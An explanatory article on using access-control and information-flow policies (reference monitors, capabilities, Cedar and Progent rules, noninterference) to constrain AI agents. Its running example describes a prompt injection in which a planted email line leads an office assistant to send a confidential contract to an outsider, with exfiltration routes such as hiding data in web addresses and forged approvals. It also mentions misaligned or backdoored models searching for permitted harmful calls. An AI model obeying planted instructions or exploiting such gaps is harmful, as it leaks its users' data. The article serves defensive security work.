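# Information-flow and access-control policies as formal specifications of harm by AI agents

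## What it takes to define an unauthorized action

An access-control policy states who may do what to which file, program or device. An information-flow policy states where data may go after someone has read it. Security engineers have worked on such rules since the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. Since 2024 researchers have applied them to AI agents, which are language models that read mail, edit files, run code and send messages on someone's behalf. These rules are attractive because a program can check every action against them, which nobody knows how to do for the instruction to avoid harm. It is still an open question how much of the potential harm from agents these rules can capture.

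### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a surrounding program turns it into an agent. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, which are functions such as one that sends an email. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with text for the user.

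The model only proposes actions, and the program can decline them, so a check can run between the proposal and the action.

The loop also leaves the agent open to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads, so that the model will follow them as if its user had given them. Before each query, the program joins the conversation into a single string, including the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of any web page the agent has fetched. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the model as giving all of this text equal authority, wherever it came from. Developers train models to resist planted instructions and add filters to catch them, but as Costa and colleagues point out, these defences work only with some probability and guarantee nothing.

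### Harm and permission

A rule that simply forbids harm is hard to specify and check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and the checker would need a detailed model of them. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful doesn't help much, since nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has suffered any. A designer can pick a measurable stand-in, but one that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

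*ToolFence* (2026) authorises tool calls without consulting a language model. It holds a list of the calls that the current task may use. When the model proposes a call, a deterministic component checks that the list has an entry for that tool with those parameters, that every sensitive argument (such as the payee of a payment) has an allowed value, and that the entry has uses left. An allowed value is either fixed in advance or taken from the output of a tool named as its source. If that source tool hasn't run yet, the call fails. The check only matches values and counts uses, so it doesn't have to judge whether a payment is a good idea.

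A specification is a statement of which behaviour is allowed or forbidden, precise enough for a machine to check. A policy is a specification of who or what may perform which action on which data or system. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the "who" its standard name, the principal, meaning the entity to which a system grants authorizations and which is accountable for their use. In a system with AI agents, a principal may be a user, an outsider, a program or the agent itself.

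The safest version of this approach defines an unauthorized action as any action that the policy does not grant. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for starting from permission in pages that Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints for a university course. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. Starting from permission also means that nobody has to list the bad things an agent might do. But the resulting definition does not refer to harm, so a policy can forbid harmless actions and allow disastrous ones.

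Policies of this kind could serve as the safety specification in a framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, who call an AI system guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs change the world. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, they note, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, not outcomes. A rule about tool calls is a rule about outputs. It would sit at about level 3 on their scale of specifications, which runs from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want), along with other hand-written rules for limited and tractable properties.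 Researchers disagree over whether such specifications can ever cover catastrophes.

### The reference monitor and what it rests on

A policy needs a component to enforce it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) called this component a reference monitor. For an agent, it is a trusted component that checks every tool call against the policy and allows or denies the call. Anderson required that the monitor be tamperproof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

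He then checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when doing work for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't fix the design either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions and nobody could test it completely.

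These requirements carry over to agents almost unchanged. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor called ARM that is the only connection between the model and its tools. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot edit the rules, and it applies four layers of fixed checks, any one of which can deny a call. ARM checks every call only if the installation leaves no other path to the tools, and an agent with a general-purpose command line might well find another path.

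A guarantee's trusted base consists of all the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and it is usually much larger than the monitor. *Agenra* (2026) offers a policy language for agents with a formally verified core, but its guarantee also depends on unverified code that translates the policy, carries each call to the monitor and passes approved calls to the tools. Anderson's concept likewise assumed correct identification of users, physical protection of the machines, protected communications and working hardware.

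Calling an agent secure raises three separate questions: what the policy permits and forbids, whether the monitor enforces it on every call, and whether the harm would still happen if every call obeyed it. *Kairos* (2026) separates the policy from its enforcement. Its monitor can intercept every effect the agent has, but deciding what to do with each effect is a separate problem. The policy blocks effects that break its rules, releases those it can confirm are allowed, and leaves the rest to a second decision procedure. Enforcement can therefore be good even when the policy doesn't determine whether an effect should be allowed.

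The gap between obeying a policy and preventing the harm is harder to close, because it remains even when enforcement is perfect. *Agenra* gives two examples. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. And if a rule allows mail only to addresses from the company directory, and someone has compromised the directory, the monitor can apply the rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong address. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) adds a subtler failure, in which every call passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks what the user authorized. For example, an assistant may have permission to read a calendar, propose meeting times and send the proposal, but choose those times for a reason it had no right to use. Detecting this requires examining how the assistant behaves across many situations, because no single message reveals it.

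### An office assistant

Suppose an office assistant has four tools. read_mail returns messages from the inbox, read_file opens a company document, send_mail sends a message to any address, and fetch_url retrieves a web page. Its user, Ann, asks for a summary of the day's mail. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction for the assistant to send a confidential contract to an address outside the company.

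The model requests read_mail, and the planted line enters the conversation. If the injection works, the model then requests read_file for the contract, followed by send_mail with the contract as the body and the outsider's address as the recipient. It then writes Ann her summary, and she may notice nothing. Every function ran as its programmers intended, and nobody stole a password. Ann has the right to read the contract and send mail, and the assistant was using her rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, where most accounts treat it as malicious text, because a party with no rights of its own has used Ann's. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into lending out its authority.

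The tool fetch_url could also leak data, even though it appears only to read. It sends a request to a server that an outsider may control, and the web address in that request can hold a fair amount of text.

What exactly makes the send_mail call unauthorized? On another day Ann might ask the assistant to send the same contract to the same address, because the recipient is the company's outside lawyer. The two calls would be identical, character for character. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build their whole account on cases like this. For them a call is a violation only relative to a context, which they write as a tuple; leaving out the time indices, it is

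*C* = (*p*, *Tr*, *M*, *E*, *S*, *G*)

where *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* the calls and results so far, *M* the agent's stored memory, *E* the state of the surrounding systems, *S* the set of sources that the system has authenticated, and *G* a graph of which source may access or influence which other. An action is secure when the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorized, the action serves that objective, the instruction behind it came from an authenticated source, and the data goes only where *G* allows. The planted order in Ann's inbox counts as an indirect prompt injection on their definition because the instruction came from an unauthorized source and sending the contract does nothing for the summary she asked for.

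A machine can check some of these conditions far better than others. The graph *G* is ordinary access control, but no program can simply look up whether an action serves a goal stated in English, or which of many inputs led a neural network to propose a call. Siu and colleagues assign those questions to "oracle functions", idealised components that define what information a perfect defence would need. They don't claim that anyone can build them perfectly.

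Practical systems therefore use a condition that a machine can check as a proxy for the one it can't. Costa and colleagues label data by how secret or trustworthy it is, so their system can block consequential calls whenever the model has untrusted text in its context. This stops the theft of the contract without judging what the model was trying to do. In its simplest form, the rule would also block a message that Ann wanted to send after the assistant had read her mail.

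### Four sources of harm

Planted text is only one way the contract could leave the company. The model may also make a mistake or pursue its own goals, or Ann may ask for something harmful. A policy that handles one of these causes may do nothing about another, so it matters a lot which of them the designer has assumed won't happen.

Most agent defences assume an outsider who plants text. In Costa and colleagues' threat model, the user, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model are all trusted. The adversary can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted places, and can watch the effects of some calls. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of how agents overstep, separates direct commands from forged policies and approvals, which mislead the agent about what it may do. Ann's outsider could write that the legal department has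 already cleared the contract for release. This would have no effect on a monitor that accepts approvals only from a channel the outsider can't write to.

An agent can also leak information without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for software developers, describes Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. The mail includes a preview of the quarterly sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not cleared to see them. An agent that drafts its replies with both messages in view may well tell Marco the numbers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* lists other conditions that push an agent past its limits without an attack, such as an instruction with unclear scope or an urgent-looking item next to the ones the task concerns. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do at a user's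 request, it can also do by mistake or because of an injection. A check on the agent's calls covers both causes because it doesn't depend on why the model proposed the call.

A model with goals of its own poses a different kind of threat. A US government request for information (Federal Register, 2026) lists uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives as a risk, alongside planted text and deliberately backdoored models. NIST, the American standards agency, also says in its announcement of the request that a model may harm security without any adversarial input. When a model simply makes mistakes, the policy will block some of its harmful calls and permit others. A model with a goal can search for permitted calls that serve it, for instance by spreading the contract over a series of web addresses for fetch_url, and Goodhart's law then begins to apply. Costa and colleagues assume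 a trusted model, which excludes this case. *Agenra* partly covers it, since it aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, but it does nothing about harmful calls that its policy permits. Backdoored models belong in the same category, because there too the model itself is the adversary.

Anderson's panel worried most about the malicious user, who by assumption has legitimate access to the system. Ann would be such a user if she wanted to sell the contract. Costa and colleagues trust her messages, whereas Siu and colleagues count an authorized user's input as a direct prompt injection if it conflicts with instructions of higher privilege, such as the developer's. This definition helps only if a principal with higher privilege than Ann has written a policy that limits her. Her employer has good reason to write one that protects the contract, but much less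 reason to protect strangers. If Ann tells the assistant to probe another firm's servers with fetch_url, no secret leaves the company, so a policy that covers only the company's own files and mail would not forbid it.

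## Permission lists and capabilities: stating which calls an agent may make

A policy that denies whatever it does not grant needs a way to record its grants. Computer security has long used the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each object (a file, a service or another program), and the subject's rights over the object in each cell. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, define the state of a system as a triple (*S*, *O*, *P*), where *S* is the set of subjects, *O* is the set of objects, and *P* is the access matrix, whose cell *P*[*s*, *o*] holds the rights, such as read or own, that *s* has over *o*. Subjects count as objects too, because one program may hold rights over another.

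For Ann's office assistant, the matrix might look like this:

| | Inbox | Contract | Outgoing mail | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | read | own, read | send | fetch |
| Assistant | read | read | send | fetch |
| Outsider | add a message | | | |

The outsider can only add a message to Ann's inbox, which anyone with her address can do. The assistant's row is nearly the same as Ann's because the assistant acts with her rights. An administrator could review this table and find nothing wrong, yet it contains every right needed to steal the contract.

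### Access lists and capabilities

Most cells of a large matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. One way is to store each column with its object, as an access-control list. The contract's list would give Ann the rights to own and read it, and the assistant the right to read it. When a program asks to open the contract, the system identifies who is asking and looks for that name on the list.

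The other way is to keep each row with its subject, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way. The assistant would hold one token for reading the inbox and another for reading the contract, and the system would honour a token without checking who presented it.

Access lists and capabilities can store the same table of permissions, but a request under an access list supplies only a name, and the system looks for some authority that fits, while a request under capabilities carries its own authority. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in a programming-language setting that the two are fundamentally different.

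The difference matters when a program works for more than one party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Administrators had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

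Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use. The company added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the user would give it a token for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give, and the file's name alone would not grant access.

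An injected agent is also a confused deputy, since it uses Ann's rights on the outsider's behalf. Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare, because the outsider doesn't need to supply a token. He can describe the contract in English, and the model will match his description to a token it already holds. Rajani and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks in a programming language, relate this freedom to integrity, the protection of actions from untrusted influence. The assistant's problem is also one of integrity, because an outsider influenced its choice of action.

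A capability system therefore stops this theft only if the assistant lacks a token for the contract, or one for sending mail to strangers, while it summarises the inbox. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that a program should run with only the rights its job needs. Capabilities suit this principle well, because a holder can pass on a weaker version of what it has. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, gives a Unix version of Hardy's fix, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler can't gain access to another file by guessing its number. Ann's mail program could likewise give the assistant a token that only lets it read today's messages.

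### Rules on tools and their arguments

Policies for agents are usually rules about tool calls. A rule can refer to a call's name and its typed arguments. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a general-purpose language for such rules, developed at Amazon Web Services. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal on a resource, and may add conditions. The engine denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a matching forbid rule overrides all permits. The language has no general loops and rules have no side effects, so evaluation always ends and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

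According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's engine ignores any rule that raises an error, for instance by referring to an attribute that doesn't exist. Ignoring a broken permit rule merely blocks something legitimate, but ignoring a broken forbid rule may let through a call it was written to stop. Cedar's validator catches most such mistakes beforehand by checking the rules against a description of the application's data.

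AWS now sells this kind of control for agents. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool request against Cedar rules before the request reaches the tool. A sample rule in a separate AWS post, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, permits a bulk discount only for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, and not for limited editions or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the model's own tool call, and the rule restricts what the model may enter there. If the rule also relied on the model to supply the customer's tier, it would not protect against prompt injection, because an injected model could enter whatever tier the rule required.

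*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system for agents. Different tasks need different rights, so a single policy for every task would either let attacks through or block calls that some tasks need. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a numerical limit, membership in a list or a text pattern. The system checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. A blocked call normally returns an error message so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

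In their running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's email contains a request to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the policy must also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow posts only to that name. But one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model that updates the policy follows that instruction, it will propose adding the tool that sends email.

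The legitimate addition and the malicious one arrive in the same way, as text that a tool returned, and Progent doesn't try to tell them apart automatically. It only determines whether an update adds permissions. Write *P*(*c*) = *c* when policy *P* lets call *c* through unchanged, and let

*A*(*P*) = { *c* | *P*(*c*) = *c* }

be the set of calls that *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and an expansion otherwise. The rules are logical formulas, so an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be satisfied, can settle the question. For each tool it checks that

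∀*v*. Φ<sub>*P′*</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*),

where Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*) is true when no forbid rule in *P* matches the arguments *v* and at least one allow rule does. Progent applies narrowings at once and sends expansions to an approver, which may be a person or a fixed setting. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

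A company can also add fixed rules for all tasks. Progent checks these first and uses the task's own policy only when no fixed rule decides the call. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the fixed rules do, but under their procedure a task policy can allow a call that the fixed rules leave undecided. A task policy can't override a fixed rule that explicitly forbids or allows a call. If Ann's company always allowed fetch_url, which looks harmless because it only reads, no task policy could stop the agent from leaking data through web addresses.

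### Rules on history

Some violations can be detected only by looking at several calls together. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the examples of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number, and an agent that overspends the budget through a series of orders, each below the threshold for approval. To catch these, AWS released Dogwood, a language that embeds Cedar and adds conditions on what the agent has already done in the session. A Dogwood policy can keep a running total, require steps in a set order, or require that a value in one call match what an earlier call returned.

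In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls in an extended form of regular expressions. The system allows a call only if the history so far plus that call could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. Variables carry values from one step to later ones. Policies can also include conditions in plain English, but a language model judges these, so enforcement is less certain than with fixed checks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies ordering rules earlier, while the model is generating its tool call, so that it produces only calls that comply.

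Limits on the number of uses fit the capability model well. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which a token for a single kind of action carries a budget and an expiry date. The gate uses up the token before the tool runs, so an injected instruction can't trigger the action again with the same token. Ann's approval of one message to the lawyer could become such a token. A history rule can also take send_mail away once the assistant has read a stranger's message, much as Costa and colleagues' system does in its simplest form.

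### Who writes the rules

Developers who write rules by hand make mistakes that are hard to see. In an example from AWS, a rule blocks discounts on limited editions until someone adds a condition that limits it to orders above 200 units. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but it no longer blocks a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items. Another faulty rule requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, so it never permits anything. AWS runs a solver over the rules to find errors like these. It also lets administrators describe a rule in English, has a language model translate it into Cedar, and checks the translation in the same way. The solver can detect a rule that permits everything or contradicts itself, but not a coherent rule with the wrong number in it, because it has no information about what the administrator wanted.

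A model can write a policy that closely fits each task, and this approach has worked well in Progent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on banking, Slack, travel and office agents, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents still completed about as many tasks. On ASB, another benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. Newer agents had lower attack success rates even without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the AgentDojo rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

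These figures come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore did not contribute to the headline result, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. The attack rate was already down to 2.5% with updates switched off, when the model wrote its policy from the user's request alone, without seeing untrusted text. Rejecting all expansions gave the best security of any automatic setting, and human review of the policies brought the rate to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them all would have been little work in these tests.

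Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that used such knowledge brought the rate to 0%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which examines an earlier version of Progent, objects that hand-written policies are error-prone and that updates made after a hostile tool result might loosen the rules. The solver check addresses the second objection only if the approver is careful. An attack that stays within the task's rights needs no expansion of them. For example, planted text might persuade a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope.

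### Whether a right can ever leak

Progent's check compares two policies at a single moment. It is harder to determine what may happen later, when people and programs pass their rights on. If Ann gives a colleague the right to share the contract, she would like to know whether some chain of permitted steps could let the outsider read it.

Harrison and colleagues formalised this question with a model in which commands change the access matrix. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it performs a short list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A starting matrix is safe for a right *r* if no sequence of commands can enter *r* into a cell that didn't already contain it. Owners may legitimately share their files,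 so this test is useful only after one removes the trusted subjects from the matrix.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds an access matrix that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol written in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's state. Each possible move of the machine has a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine ever will.

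*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, identifies two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands. It also shows that the question remains undecidable even for a single named subject and object, which is what Ann would ask about.

The question is easier to answer for restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is decidable if each command performs only one operation, though such a command cannot create a file and record its owner in the same step. It is also decidable if no command can create anything, although the computation may take impractically long. The take-grant model represents rights as a graph that a few fixed operations can change, and an algorithm can find the answer in time proportional to the size of the graph.

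The theorem matters little for an assistant with four fixed tools, none of which changes anyone's rights. It starts to matter when agents can share documents, install tools or create other agents. Cedar's solver decides whether one set of rules allows more than another, which is a different question from the theorem's. In the to-do application that Cutler and colleagues use, a list's owner can add a whole team as readers, which gives everyone on the team access without changing the rules.

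### When one tool can do everything

If Ann's company adds a tool called run_command, which runs any text as a command on the assistant's machine, a rule on tool names can allow either almost everything or nothing. Rules on arguments don't help much. A rule that allows only commands starting with "python" still allows any Python program, including one that reads the contract and posts it to a server.

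In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) propose that the model choose from a finite list of action types and that a fixed function allow or deny each choice. They prove that if the function is correct and nothing bypasses it, no model output can cause an action that is denied or missing from the list. However, a list that includes run_command covers nearly every effect an agent could cause.

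Santos-Grueiro treats commands as one case of a wider problem. Agents also write database queries, code patches and build files as text that other programs act on as instructions, and checking names and types doesn't reveal what those instructions will do. His system requires authorization for the exact effect that the receiving program would produce. In 400 runs of a coding agent, it recorded no unauthorized effects, and 231 tasks were completed safely. Someone still has to write the code that decides which effects are acceptable, and his guarantee doesn't cover whether that code is complete.

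Alternatively, the operating system can control the command at a lower level, treating the running process as the subject and files, other processes and network addresses as the objects. If the process can open only one project folder and can't connect to the network, it can't send the contract anywhere directly, whatever the command was. But the operating system handles only files and connections and has no information about Ann's request. Once it allows a connection to the company's mail server, it can't distinguish sending a summary from sending a contract.

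### What permission to read leaves open

Even a perfectly enforced matrix covers only access, and some rules concern what happens to data afterwards. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that prepares a tax return. The agent must read every receipt in a database, decide which are business expenses, and fill in a table of deductions. US law allows a deduction of only 50% for a meal, but the agent enters more.

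No access rule can prevent this error, because the agent needs to read the meal receipt and write to the expenses table. An ordinary check on the expenses table doesn't work either, since the receipt's category is stored in the other table. DAPLab asked two leading language models to check such entries against the rule. Neither got more than half of the answers right on a test in which half of the entries were violations, and the better model got half right by rejecting every entry.

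The lab solves this with rules about where data came from. If a row in the expenses table derives from a receipt in the category "Meal", its business share may not exceed 50%, and the system removes any row that breaks the rule. A second rule requires every expense to derive from a real receipt, so the agent can't invent one. The system enforces both rules by rewriting the agent's database query before it runs, which adds almost nothing to the running time. So far the rules follow data only within a single query. An agent that first copied the receipts into an intermediate table and then filled in its expenses from there would bypass them, and the lab is working on extending the rules to cover this.

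## Noninterference: stating that secrets and outsiders have no effect

Information-flow policies govern what happens to information after someone has been permitted to read it. The strictest of them, noninterference, requires that a secret have no effect on what an outsider can see. Applied to trust instead of secrecy, the same definition requires that an outsider have no effect on what the assistant does.

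### Labels and their order

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, attaches a label to every file, variable and user, and defines a relation between labels, where *A* → *B* means that information labeled *A* may flow to a place labeled *B*. The simplest useful system has two labels, public and secret, and allows public data to flow to secret places but not the reverse.

If the rules let data flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, they must also let it flow from *A* to *C*, because two permitted steps would take it there anyway. A value computed from data labelled *A* and data labelled *B* needs a label too. Denning writes this label *A* ⊕ *B*, the lowest label to which both *A* and *B* may flow, and it is now usually called the join. If a rule let a program store *a* + *b* somewhere but not *a* alone, the program could set *b* to zero and store *a* there anyway.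 The label of the sum must therefore be at least as restrictive as the label of each part. A finite set of labels with a lowest member and a join for every pair is a lattice.

This structure makes checking simple because, in a lattice, if each operation respects the flow relation, so does any sequence of operations. Harrison and colleagues' question about leaking rights is undecidable in general, and Denning was looking for restrictions that make security easy to decide.

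Trust works in the same way, with the labels trusted and untrusted. Trusted data may flow to untrusted places, but untrusted data may not flow to trusted ones. Ann's request may shape a reply to a stranger, but a stranger's message may not shape her company's list of approved payees. Combining the two orders gives four labels, and data may move only if both orders allow it:

| Label | Example | May flow to |
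|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | the company's published price list | anywhere |
| Trusted, secret | the contract | places that accept secrets |
| Untrusted, public | the outsider's message | places that accept untrusted data |
| Untrusted, secret | a summary of both | places that accept both |

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) write these labels as sets of marks, with U for untrusted and S for secret. Trusted public data has the empty set, and data may flow only to a label that contains all of the data's marks. The join of two labels is their union. A summary made from the contract, labelled {S}, and the outsider's message, labelled {U}, gets the label {U, S}.

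### Secrets may not flow down, untrusted data may not flow up

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a mathematical model of a computer system and exact definitions of security and compromise. The Bell-LaPadula model, which grew out of this work, has two rules. A program may read a file only if the file's label may flow to the program's label, and it may write to a file only if the program's label may flow to the file's. Engineers summarise the rules as "no read up, no write down", because military diagrams put top secret at the top. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats the model as a way to enforce an information-flow policy of Denning's kind.

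The read rule alone would let a program with secret clearance copy the contract into a public file. With both rules, data can pass from file *a* to file *b* through program *p* only if *a* → *p* → *b*, and so *a* → *b*. Denning points out that this covers every flow through the program, however indirect. The drawback is that the program's label doesn't depend on what the program has actually read. If Ann's assistant is cleared for the contract, it can't write to any outsider, even to confirm a lunch.

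The Biba model reverses these rules to protect integrity. Under its strict version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. In *SPA*, a paper about agents that keep data between requests, Girrens and Wang (2026) state the aim for agents: low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Secrecy labels can't enforce this. For example, a company directory needs no secrecy because everyone may read it, but very few people should be able to change it.

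The strict version would stop a trusted assistant from reading a stranger's mail. A looser version lets the assistant read it but lowers the assistant's trust level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Costa and colleagues' simplest rule works similarly.

### Removing the secret inputs

Rules about reading and writing describe a mechanism. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) objects that such rules give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate, and that an engineer can easily build a system that obeys the letter of such a rule but is obviously insecure.

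Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by its effect on an observer. They treat the system as a machine that carries out commands from its users one at a time and shows each user some output. Let *G* be a group of users, for instance everyone with secret clearance, and let *u* be an observer outside the group. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every sequence of commands *w*,

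view<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) = view<sub>*u*</sub>(purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*)).

Here view<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) is what *u* sees after the machine carries out the command sequence *w*, and purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) is *w* with every command from a member of *G* deleted. If the equation holds, *u* sees exactly what *u* would have seen had the cleared users done nothing.

The definition also covers leaks that a list of permissions tends to miss. Suppose the commands that create, change and delete a file must not interfere with *u*, and the file doesn't exist at the start. However anyone uses those commands, *u* must keep getting the reply that no such file exists. An "access denied" error after someone creates the file would violate the equation, even though it reveals none of the file's contents.

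Goguen and Meseguer define a policy as a set of noninterference statements. A military secrecy policy states, for each security level, that users at that level or above do not interfere with users below it. Before any proof, someone must find out what a community of users needs, express those needs formally and model the system. Goguen and Meseguer considered only the last step, proving that the model meets the policy, to be pure mathematics. Their approach does not cover secrets that a reader can infer from data he is allowed to see.

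### Comparing two runs

An agent's secrets are usually documents that already exist when it starts, so recent work compares two runs that start with different documents. Let *P* be the program, and *P*(*s*) the state in which it ends when it starts from state *s*. Noninterference for an observer with label *n* is then

*s* ≈<sub>*n*</sub> *t* ⇒ *P*(*s*) ≈<sub>*n*</sub> *P*(*t*), for all starting states *s* and *t*.

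The relation ≈<sub>*n*</sub> holds between two states when they agree on everything whose label may flow to *n*, and the arrow means "implies". If two starting states look alike to the observer, the runs from them must too.

The two definitions agree if the secrets are treated as inputs. Two input sequences *w* and *w′* are alike if deleting the secret inputs from each leaves the same sequence. If Goguen and Meseguer's equation holds, the observer's views of *w* and *w′* both equal his view of that shared sequence, so they equal each other. Conversely, *w* and purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) are always alike, because purging a second time deletes nothing, so the two-run condition implies the equation.

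Both formulas are impractical to check directly because there are endlessly many sequences and pairs of states. Rushby gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which replaces them with three conditions on single steps. First, if two states look alike to *u*, then *u*'s own actions must produce the same output in both. Second, the same action taken in two states that look alike to *u* must lead to states that still look alike to *u*. Third, an action by someone who must not interfere with *u* must leave the state looking unchanged to *u*. The proof compares the two runs step by step. An action by a party allowed to interfere with *u* happens in both runs and keeps them alike, while a forbidden party's action happens in only one and changes nothing that *u* can see.

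### The office assistant, run twice

For secrecy, the observer is the outsider, who sees the mail that reaches his address and the requests that reach his server. In both runs, Ann asks for a summary of the day's mail and the planted message is in her inbox. The runs differ only in the contract, which gives a price of 4 million dollars in the first and 6 million in the second. The outsider has no right to see either version, so the starting states look alike to him.

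If the model ignores the planted instruction, he receives nothing in either run, so comparing the runs reveals no leak. If it obeys, he receives one contract in the first run and another in the second, and the assistant has violated noninterference. The outcome is the same if the model translates the contract into French, sends only its gist, or hides the price in a web address that it passes to fetch_url, and nobody had to list these routes in advance. A message that only thanks the outsider, in the same words in both runs, is not a violation, even if Ann never wanted to send it.

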